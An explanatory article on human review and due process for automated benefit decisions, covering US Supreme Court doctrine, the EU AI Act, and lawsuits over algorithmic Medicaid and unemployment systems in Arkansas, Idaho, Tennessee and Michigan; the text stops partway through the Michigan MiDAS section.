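# Human review of automated decisions about benefits, insurance and credit under the EU AI Act and US due process law

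## What a human review step is and what due process requires

Government agencies, insurers and lenders use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which medical claims to pay and who may borrow. Where a mistake could deprive someone of income or care, the law often requires a human review step, in which a person must examine the system's output and can change it. In the United States, part of that law comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, under which government may not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure. The European Union relies more on legislation, including its AI Act of 2024. Either kind of rule may determine whether a person must take part, whether that person can change the outcome, or what someone can do about a wrong decision. A procedure that handles one of these matters well can still fail badly on another.

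### Where the reviewer stands

In an invented case, a school bus driver receives a monthly state allowance, which the law gives to anyone who earns less than $1,500 a month. At her annual check, she files a claim to continue it and reports monthly earnings of $1,200. The agency's software compares her form with a wage database, finds $3,600, and marks the claim for denial. The database figure is wrong because her employer entered three months' pay in a field meant for one month's.

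A caseworker could decide the claim before seeing the software's result. If the file contained a pay slip, he would probably approve the claim, and somebody would then check the wage record because the two results differed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this kind of independent judgment among the known remedies for reviewers who simply adopt a machine's answer. It doesn't help when the caseworker and the software rely on the same bad data. If the file holds only the wage record, he will deny the claim too. It is also expensive, because the agency still pays for a full human decision on every claim and saves no labour by using the software.

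The agency can save labour by showing the caseworker the proposed denial and asking him to approve or reject it. A person still sees every case, and a reviewer who opens the pay slip will find the mistake. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Data Governance* recounts that flight crews have followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. Workload makes the problem worse. A caseworker who must review 200 proposed denials in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people play around AI systems in operation, points out that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, is necessary to the process but does not oversee it.

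Suppose instead that denials take effect at once and staff check a random one in twenty. The driver now has only a 5% chance of review, which protects her poorly, but the agency learns a good deal more. If it issues 10,000 denials and 10% are wrong, a sample of 500 should contain about 50 mistakes. Staff would see that quarterly wages had repeatedly been entered in monthly fields, a pattern no single file could show. Finding that pattern helps the driver only if the agency reopens the cases it did not sample.

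How cases reach the sample also matters. If the software forwards only the cases it scores as uncertain, hers may never arrive, because a clean match to a wage record looks certain. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, argues from a small routing experiment that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent reviewers is not enough. The experiment covered one model and one task and did not observe reviewers at work, so it supports the point about routing but provides little evidence about how reviewers handle the cases they get.

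Some designers let software sort cases but not refuse them. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed tool for allocating humanitarian aid, ranks households in a queue for a person to judge, under the rule that the system "may not reject anyone on its own." This rule gives less protection to households at the bottom of the queue if the money runs out before staff get to them.

The last point at which a person can review the decision is on appeal. The driver can supply a pay slip and an explanation that the agency may not have, so an appeal can catch errors in the data that reviewers working from the file would miss. But an appeal helps only the people who file one. *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets*, a study by IRRPP, a research institute at the University of Illinois Chicago, found that recipients contested only 7% of the tickets that the city had no valid ground to write. Someone who loses an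 allowance has more reason to appeal than someone with a parking fine, but probably has less time and money to do so.

Laws often distinguish automated decisions from decision support, and the placement of human review affects which category a decision falls into. An automated decision takes effect without a person having judged the individual case. Decision support is software output for a person to weigh before deciding. The driver's denial is automated if the agency reviews only a sample of cases and hers is not in it, or if the first person to read her file is the appeal officer. If a caseworker approves each output, the same denial counts as decision support, even if he never opened the pay slip.

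Labelling a decision as human-reviewed can have legal consequences. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reserves some protections for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Humanwashing* (2026), an essay critical of the reassurance that "human in the loop" is supposed to give, asks what anyone will learn about decisions that fall outside those protections because a human had some part in them. The essay also notes that the UK's data protection regulator insists that human input into decision support be "meaningful".

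### Property, notice and the chance to be heard

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the states to provide due process, and the Fifth requires the same of the federal government. Both restrain government, so a private insurer or bank that turns somebody down ordinarily owes no due process. According to *Overview of Procedural Due Process in Civil Cases* (2022), part of the official commentary Constitution Annotated, the core requirements are notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal. How elaborate the hearing must be depends on what is at stake.

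Due process applies only when a person has a protected interest to lose. For benefits, that means a property interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), Justice Stewart wrote for the Supreme Court that a property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which is more than a need or a hope. David Roth had taught for one year at a Wisconsin state university under a fixed-term appointment. No statute or university rule promised him another year, so he had no property interest in one, and the university didn't owe him reasons or a hearing when it chose not to rehire him. People on welfare do have a property interest in their benefits because a statute defines who qualifies.

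Stewart noted that the welfare recipients who had won an earlier case had not yet shown that they met the eligibility rules, but they still had a right to a hearing where they could try to do so. An agency therefore cannot use its software's finding that the bus driver is ineligible to argue that she has nothing to protect, because her eligibility is still in dispute.

Notice must give the driver enough information to dispute the decision. According to the Constitution Annotated, the recipient must be able to determine what the government proposes and what she must do to prevent it. A letter stating only "income exceeds limit" would puzzle the driver, but one that gave the employer's name, the month and the figure of $3,600 would let her see the mistake almost at once.

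The earlier welfare case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), concerned the timing and form of the hearing. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, held that a state must offer welfare recipients a pre-deprivation hearing, meaning a chance to be heard before the government takes away the benefit. He reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare during a dispute may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that having to search for food and rent then makes it harder to fight the agency.

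The case is useful here because New York City already had human review at several stages. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and then persuade a unit supervisor. The supervisor sent a letter giving reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record and could add a written statement. Up to three officials therefore looked at a case before payments stopped, and each could halt the cut. A full hearing with back pay was available afterwards. Brennan found no constitutional fault in the city's notice, but the procedure still failed because recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision, speak to that official, or question the witnesses against them. He reasoned that most recipients could not write effectively on their own behalf, and that the caseworker who had gathered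 the evidence against them was a poor choice to present their side.

The hearing he required is fairly informal, but the person running it must be impartial and not have taken part in the determination under review. The decision must rest on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and the official should state the reasons for it and indicate the supporting evidence. An official who could report only that the software had marked the driver ineligible would presumably struggle to provide those reasons and evidence.

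### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later the Court declined to extend the same hearing to disability benefits. Eldridge had received Social Security disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended, considered his written reply, and stopped the payments. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, upheld the procedure and set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much process a person is due:

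- The private interest that the government's action affects. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so Powell thought the typical recipient less exposed than someone on welfare, while conceding that the wait from cutoff to a decision after a hearing exceeded a year.
- The risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards. Disability decisions turn mostly on medical reports, which doctors can convey well in writing, and Eldridge's representative could see the file and answer it before the cutoff.
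- The government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra procedure would take. Hearings on demand would cost something, and so would benefits paid to ineligible people while they waited.

Brennan dissented, calling the Court's view of the hardship speculative. He pointed to indications in the record that, after the payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on the Eldridge home and the family ended up sleeping in one bed.

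The parties also disputed how often the agency made mistakes. The reversal rate, the share of re-examined decisions that reviewers overturn, was 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions. Reversals came to 12.2% of all terminations, including those nobody appealed, and 3.3% after excluding reversals at the early reconsideration stage. None of these figures is the true error rate. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would raise the first figure, and all three figures omit wrongful terminations that nobody challenged. Recipients could also submit new evidence on appeal, so some reversals may reflect a fuller file rather than a mistake in the original decision. Powell treated the statistics as relevant but not controlling.

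The factors might be turned into a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose an agency plans to terminate benefits in 10,000 cases and 10% of those decisions are wrong, so 1,000 people would lose benefits they qualify for. Human review costs $30 a case and catches half the errors. Reviewing every case would then cost $300,000 and prevent 500 wrongful terminations, or $600 for each one prevented. If a wrongful termination deprives a family of $400 a month for six months, a total of $2,400, the review seems worth its cost.

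The result depends on how well reviewers perform. If automation bias leads them to catch only one error in ten, the same $300,000 prevents 100 wrongful cuts at $3,000 each, and the review step looks like poor value by this calculation. The cost per wrongful cut prevented is also $3,000 if reviewers catch errors at the original rate but the error rate is 2%. The calculation also leaves out correct terminations that a reviewer mistakenly reverses.

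Courts do not generally decide cases this way, partly because nobody has the necessary figures. An agency that knew which 10% of its terminations were wrong would not need the review, and estimating the share means re-examining a good sample of cases. The losses are also hard to compare, because losing $400 affects a household with savings differently from one without. Powell wrote that financial cost "alone is not a controlling weight" and that the decision involved more than an ad hoc weighing of burdens. He gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who run the program, which has no obvious dollar value. The Constitution Annotated notes that the Court has at times also recognised a value in being able to defend oneself even when it cannot change the result, which a tally of prevented errors leaves out.

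One prominent exception is *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, in which Judge Posner (1997) considered whether police officers had to attend hearings on the parking tickets they wrote. He supposed that 5% of findings would be wrong without the officer and that attendance would halve this. With an average fine of $55, attendance would save an innocent driver $1.38 on average and take about two hours of police time per hearing. Posner called these calculations "inexact, to say the least" and thought the conclusion obvious without them, so he used the numbers more to illustrate the point than to prove it. He was more critical of the appeal process, which he dismissed as an illusory remedy because going to court cost $200 and the fine was at most $100.

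Posner also suggested that *Goldberg* might have little force after *Mathews*, but that seems too strong for welfare. In *Mathews*, Powell distinguished *Goldberg* rather than overruling it, on the ground that welfare goes to people at the margin of subsistence.

Neither ruling requires a human to make the first decision. People made it in both cases, so the US Supreme Court considered only the recipient's chance to answer before the money stopped. The Court came closest to the question in this period in *Dixon v. Love* (1977), a case about driving licences. Illinois assigned points to traffic offences and revoked the licence of anyone suspended three times in ten years, with a hearing only afterwards. The Court upheld the scheme and saw it as an advantage that the decisions were "largely automatic", because objective rules gave drivers clearer warning and treated similar drivers alike. It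 observed that a prior hearing might give a driver a sense of "more personal attention" but would protect no substantive right.

That reasoning relies on the fact that Love, the truck driver who sued, did not dispute his speeding convictions and had the opportunity for a full court hearing on each. The bus driver disputes the one number on which her case depends, and nobody has heard her objection. Applying a rule mechanically is much safer when the person affected has already had a chance to contest the underlying facts at a hearing.

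The EU AI Act places duties on the makers and users of certain AI systems that they must meet before any harm occurs, whereas due process claims usually reach a court because someone has lost a benefit, or is about to, and sues. The Act calls the maker a provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. It calls the user a deployer, such as a benefits office or a bank that uses the system under its own authority. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", as *AllotNet* quotes the Act. The Act requires human oversight of these systems, meaning that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them. The bus driver's agency would therefore have obligations about its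 software and its reviewers before it processed her claim.

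## Arkansas: Medicaid home-care hours set by a formula

Medicaid is the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules and with a large share of federal money. In Arkansas, a Medicaid program called ARChoices sends aides to the homes of people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. The aides help them wash, dress, eat and get out of bed for a set number of hours a week. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services stopped letting nurses set the hours and began using a formula, and seven years of lawsuits followed.

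### How the formula set the hours

For about 17 years the department had relied on nurses' judgment, according to Midpage, which publishes digests of court opinions. A nurse assessed each recipient and decided how many hours they needed, up to a ceiling. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) puts the ceilings at 48 hours a week in a program for older people and 56 in one for younger people. The department merged the two programs into ARChoices when it introduced the formula.

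Under the new system a nurse still assessed each person, recording their diagnoses and the answers to questions about their needs. Software used those entries to sort the person into one of several Resource Utilization Groups, categories meant to contain people who need similar amounts of care. Each group had a fixed allotment of hours, which everyone in it received. Most recipients were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week. Larger allotments went to people who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding.

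The nurse's answers therefore affected the number of hours, but she could no longer change the number the software produced. Suppose she visits a man who lives with his brother, and the brother has just started working nights. If no question in the assessment captures this, she can't add hours for it, although a year earlier she could have. Because she couldn't change the result, her visit was not a human review step, even though a person took part in every case.

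A reasonable argument for the change was that a formula gives the same hours to any two people who give the same answers. Nurses with wide discretion may disagree, so a recipient's care could depend on which nurse assessed her. The department also said it had no choice, because the federal waiver authorising ARChoices required the formula. EU law may not class something so mechanical as an AI system, but the formula's simplicity did not help recipients who wanted to know why their hours had fallen.

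Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that sued the state, reported in *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) that 47% of participants lost hours. A much smaller group, the recipients who later sued in state court, alleged that their own hours were cut by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce the old maximum of 56 hours a week to about 32, or from eight hours a day to roughly four and a half. The 43% figure probably overstates the typical loss, because these plaintiffs had profound physical disabilities and the people who lose most are the most likely to sue. The plaintiffs described going without food, remaining in soiled clothing, missing treatments and running a greater risk of falls, according to Midpage's digest.

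At least one cut seems to have come from a fault in the software rather than from the formula itself. Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. The new system reduced her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Over five working days, that is seven hours a day instead of just over nine, which would not cover most full-time jobs. When her lawsuit came to trial, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who had invented the algorithms, found that the state's software sorted people incorrectly and had placed Jacobs in a less severe category than she belonged in.

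That account comes from her lawyers, and the court's short written judgment doesn't mention the error. If their account is right, a nurse with authority to override the result might well have questioned the category as soon as she saw it. Tracing the problem to the software was much harder, and Jacobs's family could not realistically have done it from a letter announcing fewer hours.

### Jacobs v. Gillespie: explaining the cut to the recipient

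Jacobs and another recipient, Bradley Ledgerwood, sued the department's director, Cindy Gillespie, in federal court in May 2016. Judge D. P. Marshall put the case on hold until July, when he thought the dispute was ripe. In an order that month in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Marshall (2016) dismissed Ledgerwood's claims for lack of standing, meaning that Ledgerwood did not at the time have an injury the court could address. Marshall ordered the department not to reduce Jacobs's hours before a final decision. But he declined to stop the department from using its assessment tool or to interfere with ARChoices more broadly, so everyone else remained subject to the new system.

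After a three-day trial in October, Marshall ruled partly for each side. Jacobs won her notice claims under the Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act. Legal Aid reported that the department had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change. Like the bus driver, Jacobs's family needed the reasons to dispute the decision. If a letter gives only the new number of hours, the family can't tell whether the nurse recorded a wrong answer, the software chose the wrong group, or the group's allotment is too low, and each problem calls for different evidence.

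The state won on a claim about "ascertainable standards". Due process requires an agency to use standards that people can find out in advance, so that officials don't grant and refuse benefits as they please. Marshall gave his reasons orally and the written judgment does not repeat them, but a formula is hard to attack on this ground because it assigns a definite result to every set of answers. The old system, in which a nurse chose the number of hours she thought right, would have been more vulnerable, so this part of due process can favour a formula over a human decision-maker.

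Marshall dismissed without prejudice Jacobs's claims about hearings, which left her free to bring them again. He therefore did not decide what kind of hearing the department owed her. He also did not require a nurse or anyone else to choose her hours. The department could keep using the formula as long as it explained the results.

The judgment formally covered only Jacobs, although according to Legal Aid the department promised in court to fix its notices for everyone. Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), a record of the filings, lists an award of $83,787.30 in fees and costs, most of it for 378.9 hours of legal work. Jacobs's estate had taken her place in the case by the time Marshall made the award in July 2017. Very few recipients could find a lawyer to spend nearly 380 hours contesting a cut of 11 hours a week, so an individual right to an explanation will do little for most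 people unless the agency changes its letters without waiting for each of them to sue.

### Ledgerwood: telling the public about the rule

A separate case in state court rested on a different kind of notice. The Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and let the public respond before adopting it, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. This notice describes a rule that will apply to many people, whereas a due process notice explains a decision to the person it affects. If a due process notice is inadequate, the agency can't lawfully go ahead with that recipient's cut, but an inadequate rulemaking notice may leave the agency unable to apply the rule to anybody.

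Seven recipients argued that the department's late 2015 notice about renewing and combining its home-care programs did not disclose that it would adopt Resource Utilization Groups. A reader would not have learned that nurses were about to lose their discretion, and would have had no reason to object. Circuit Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reducing the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the department appealed.

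According to Midpage's digest of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the department argued that it had substantially complied with the notice requirement and that recipients actually knew about the change. It also argued that their injuries were speculative or could be repaired with money, and that they should have used the department's own appeals before going to court. The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld Griffen's order. It agreed that the recipients would suffer harm that money could not repair and would probably prove that the rulemaking notice was defective, which was enough for a temporary order. It also held that people facing such harm did not have to finish the department's appeals first. The court did not rule on whether the formula was accurate or whether software could replace nurses.

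In his final ruling, on 14 May 2018, Griffen found that the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting the formula. He barred it from using the formula until it had adopted the rules by the correct procedure. This order protected far more people than Marshall's had. The department said the order also left it unable to enrol anyone new or regularly assess the 8,800 people already in the program.

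The department responded within the week with an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip public notice when there is "an imminent peril to the public health, safety or welfare", or when they must comply with federal law. The department argued that Griffen's order had created the emergency, and the Legislative Council, a panel of lawmakers, approved the rule. Griffen suspended it, called it a "deliberate and calculated disobedience" of his order, and held the department in contempt. As the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported, he ordered the department to publish statistics on the assessments it had failed to carry out, and referred three of its officials to the state committee that oversees lawyers' conduct.

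The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019 by five votes to two. Justice Shawn Womack reasoned that Griffen had told the department to promulgate its rules properly and that it "did just that", since the Act permits emergency rules. Even if Griffen disagreed with the department's reasons for declaring an emergency, the department had not breached his order. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) notes that the court dismissed as moot the department's other appeal, against the order suspending the emergency rule.

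The parties also disagreed about whether nurses could go back to setting the hours. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, said they could. If so, the department had another way to assess people, and there was largely no emergency. The department replied that its federal waiver required the formula. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, pointed out that the department had not indicated that it had asked the federal Medicaid agency whether it would accept another method. That seems a fair criticism of the emergency rule, but it doesn't quite answer the majority, who had to decide only whether the department had broken the express terms of Griffen's order. The court never settled whether the department could have returned the decision to nurses.

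By then the ban had been over for six months. After Griffen suspended the emergency rule, the department invited public comments, held five hearings around the state and adopted a permanent rule governing the formula. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018. The department then faced a backlog of almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue annual assessments. The Supreme Court later also dismissed the department's appeal against the original ban because the new rule had made the dispute moot, according to Justia's *Arkansas Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

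Only Marshall's judgment rested on due process. The 2017 decision and the 2018 ban concerned rulemaking procedure, and the 2019 decision concerned contempt of an order about that procedure. None of these rulings gave recipients a right to have a person decide their hours. The department could satisfy Marshall by giving better reasons and Griffen by consulting the public, while keeping the same formula and the same limits on nurses.

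Striking down the rule for lack of public notice was still a powerful remedy while it lasted, because it stopped the formula across the whole program without requiring each recipient to prove a mistake. Public comment also lets people object to the formula's design. A recipient who thinks the allotment is too low for everyone in her group gains little from even a perfect explanation of why she belongs to it. But the remedy delays everyone, including new applicants, and the agency can reject the objections after hearing them.

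### The 2019 system and Elder v. Gillespie

The department soon replaced the lawfully adopted formula. The Legislative Council approved rules for another method in December 2018, and the department began using it in January 2019. Outside nurses carried out an assessment called ARIA, and the results led to a care plan and a letter telling the recipient the department's decision. The lawsuit that followed, *Elder v. Gillespie*, treats ARIA as another algorithmic tool. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers, describes it as technically simpler than the old system but more drastic, because it found 30% of the people in the program ineligible for any care. Within a few months, about 30 people who had lost their places had contacted Legal Aid. The assessments had found some of them not disabled enough for ARChoices and others too disabled.

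The new lawsuit was mainly about timing. Federal and state rules required the department to give at least ten days' notice before a cut took effect, and to continue the benefits of anyone who appealed in time. *Goldberg* had established the constitutional basis for this protection in welfare cases almost fifty years earlier. Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor had all received ARChoices care for years. They appealed immediately and asked to keep their care during the appeal, but the department cut them off anyway, and they went without help at home for several months. Their lawyers say they had told the state more than 20 times that stopping benefits before an appeal was illegal.

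The department restored benefits to all three and conceded that it had made mistakes, but only after they sued or a lawyer intervened. The plaintiffs alleged that the department routinely operated this way, and that benefits stopped automatically for people who had no advocate. If so, the appeal process mainly protected people with legal help, although everyone had a formal right to appeal.

Restoring the benefits did not make up for the months without care, and suing for that loss is difficult. Sovereign immunity generally bars people from suing a state in federal court for money they lost in the past, so they can usually obtain only an order about future conduct. Qualified immunity protects officials sued personally unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. The plaintiffs sued the officials in their official capacity for an order against the department's practices,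 and personally for damages.

The officials asked the federal trial court to dismiss the case, lost, and appealed. In December 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against them. Midpage reports that the judges allowed the claim for future relief because the department reassessed recipients every year under the same system, so at least Elder still faced a real risk of another interruption. Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* reports that the court held that recipients have a clearly established right to adequate notice of a reduction or loss of benefits, and saw no fundamental difference between this case and Jacobs's. The officials therefore could not use qualified immunity to end the lawsuit at that stage. The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case, and did not find that any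 official had violated their rights.

The department settled the case before trial in July 2023 for $460,000. Each plaintiff received $120,000, and Legal Aid received $100,000 for fees and costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*. The department also agreed to rewrite its notices, to give recipients 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and to meet Legal Aid at least quarterly and report how many timely appeals it received.

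The settlement's most useful term for the roughly 11,000 people then in ARChoices is probably that anyone who appeals in time automatically keeps their benefits during the appeal unless they opt out. Previously, recipients had to appeal and also state that they wanted their benefits to continue, a step that someone frightened or confused by the letter could miss. Because the department must pay for care until the appeal is over, a mistaken assessment also does less harm in the meantime. The settlement did not require the department to return the decision to nurses or prove that its assessment was accurate.

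### Idaho: a court examines the formula's accuracy

A federal court in Idaho had already gone further than any of the Arkansas rulings. *K.W. v. Armstrong* involved about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, for whom the state's Medicaid program set an annual budget in dollars. An assessor visited each person, filled in an inventory of needs and typed the answers into software called the budget tool. The tool began with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements, giving $30,167.94 before further adjustments. The state changed the tool in 2011, and many budgets fell. The state's letters gave the new amount without explaining the decrease, according to Midpage's digest of an appeal in the case.

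The early rulings in the case, like Marshall's, were about those letters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), by Judge Lynn Winmill, then examined how the state had built the tool. Officials had started with 3,512 records and thrown out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems or lacked essential data, and one listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The software ended up using 733 records, about a fifth of the original. The state argued that this was still a statistically significant sample. Winmill accepted that it might be, but thought so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. The state's own analyst had also noticed that the data under-represented one region. Officials knew they should recalculate the tool every year but had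 not, and they had never checked how many people received too little.

Idaho estimated that the tool produced an inadequate budget for 10% to 15% of participants. Before the state abolished reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure, reviewers had increased 62% of the budgets they examined. Winmill treated this as further reason to doubt the tool. But the 62% covers only the budgets that were reviewed, so it is compatible with the state's estimate. If a fifth of participants had asked for reconsideration and 62% of them had succeeded, reviewers would have increased about 12% of all budgets. Reviewers who could change the tool's figure often did, so the human review step that Idaho abolished seemed to be working.

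The reviews that remained were much weaker. One of two program managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no statute or regulation defined. People whose requests were refused were not told why. If a participant appealed over the services in her care plan, the hearing officer could send the case back for reconsideration but could not change the budget or approve the services. The state also kept the assessment booklet out of hearings because its publisher claimed copyright and confidentiality, even though a few points scored in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. And 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them who might help them through these reviews.

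Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process. Weighing the *Mathews* factors, he also found fault with the undefined standard, the missing reasons and the ban on the booklet. He upheld the complaint about the standard against a human reviewer who had only her own judgment to apply, whereas Marshall, in the Arkansas case, had rejected a similar ascertainable-standards claim against a formula. Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining the standard, opening the booklet to challenge and finding every participant a suitable representative. He did not require a plan to restore reconsideration. The representative would help the participant appeal but would have no say in the decision.

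Examining the tool's accuracy addresses a problem that better letters do not, but fixing the tool has been very slow. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to correct it, so Winmill left the parties to work out a replacement, and they reached a class settlement in 2016. The state later considered a different assessment, whose publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual. In 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including during appeals, "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho (2023), which represents the participants. She suggested that the state could instead supply independent assessors who had read the manual and could testify for participants, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.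 ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, says that the state still had no fair new system, more than nine years after Winmill's ruling.

### Tennessee: software that overlooked ways to qualify

The software in *A.M.C. v. Smith* decided whether people qualified for Medicaid at all. Tennessee's program, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people, who can qualify through dozens of categories. In March 2019 the state introduced a computer system called TEDS to determine eligibility. After a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects had stopped TEDS from consistently considering every category, even when TennCare already had the necessary information. Some of the overlooked categories were for people with disabilities, so he found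 a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. One such category covers some adults who became disabled before age 22 and lose a federal benefit because they begin receiving Social Security when a parent dies. Under Medicaid rules, the state must ignore that new income. Software that fails to check the category would count the income and could wrongly find the person ineligible.

Crenshaw also found due process violations in the letters and the appeals. TennCare told people it had considered every basis for eligibility when it had not, and cited a 95-page compendium of regulations to support its decisions. It left out information about a 90-day period in which people could have their eligibility reconsidered. Its policy was to refuse a hearing unless the appeal raised what officials considered a "valid factual dispute". The software's mistakes were therefore particularly hard to correct,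 because a person who didn't know that TEDS had skipped a category could hardly explain the mistake well enough to get a hearing. The plaintiffs lost on other points, including their claim that TennCare gave disabled people too little in-person help. Crenshaw's findings concerned what TEDS failed to consider and how people could challenge the result, and did not depend on whether an employee had approved each termination.

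The opinion decided only that the state was liable. According to Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs, Crenshaw sent the parties to mediation and would hold a hearing on what the state must do if mediation failed. Crenshaw (2024) confirmed in an order of 19 September 2024 that his ruling was not a final judgment. Either side's time to appeal would start only when he entered one, after a successful mediation or at the end of any further proceedings.

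## Michigan: how computer and staff found unemployment fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for suspected fraud, decide whether someone had committed it, and collect the penalty. When MiDAS issued a fraud finding without a staff decision, the state called it auto-adjudication.

US states pay weekly unemployment benefits to people who have lost their jobs, and reduce the payments when recipients earn wages. States can generally recover overpayments, but an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant knowingly made a false statement or hid something relevant. A payroll record may show that the state overpaid a claimant, but it can't usually show whether the claimant lied or misread the form.

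### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS, which he called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", ran on logic trees. These are fixed sequences of rules in which each fact or answer leads to another rule or to a result. The agency supplied the rules, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, coded them.

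An automated case began when MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed. This was only a fraud flag, and the discrepancy could be an artefact of how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported their earnings by the week. When the agency had no weekly figures, it divided the quarterly total evenly across the weeks, a practice known as income spreading. Suppose a man is out of work for six weeks, then finds a job and earns $6,500 in the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, his pay comes to $500 a week, so he appears to have concealed $3,000 during the six weeks for which he truthfully reported no earnings.

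The agency's notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, put her wages at $733.45 and her overpayment at $362 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. She cited the identical amounts as evidence of income spreading. Cole later admitted fraud when she settled her debt to the state, so her case illustrates income spreading but does not show that she had reported her wages correctly.

MiDAS next sent a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the logic tree produced a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant had indicated on the same form that she hadn't meant to give false information. Lawson noted that MiDAS had no programming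 for determining intent.

The questionnaire was also hard to answer usefully. Lawson quoted a typical one in the March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. It referred to "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" and warned that the agency would decide on "available information" if the claimant didn't reply. It listed the penalties for fraud, but not what the claimant had supposedly done, and didn't warn that silence would lead to a fraud finding. The agency's previous questionnaire had included both the allegation and the warning. Like the bus driver whose letter stated only "income exceeds limit", a claimant who read the new form carefully still wouldn't know which employer or weeks to explain.

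### The penalty and the collection

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. It sent a notice explaining the overpayment, another alleging fraud, and a list of the amounts due. The two notices had the same title and form number. The fraud notice included the words "your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information" but did not describe the actions. On top of repayment, the agency charged a penalty of twice any overpayment under $500 and four times any overpayment of $500 or more.

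Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits from January to June 2013. Her case began with her former employer's protest to the agency that she had quit voluntarily, rather than with a wage mismatch. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not respond. Just over a year later the agency, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud and billed her for $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380. If she had quit without a good reason, she might have owed the $7,095. The penalty, four-fifths of the bill, depended on her intent, which the agency inferred from her failure to answer the questionnaire.

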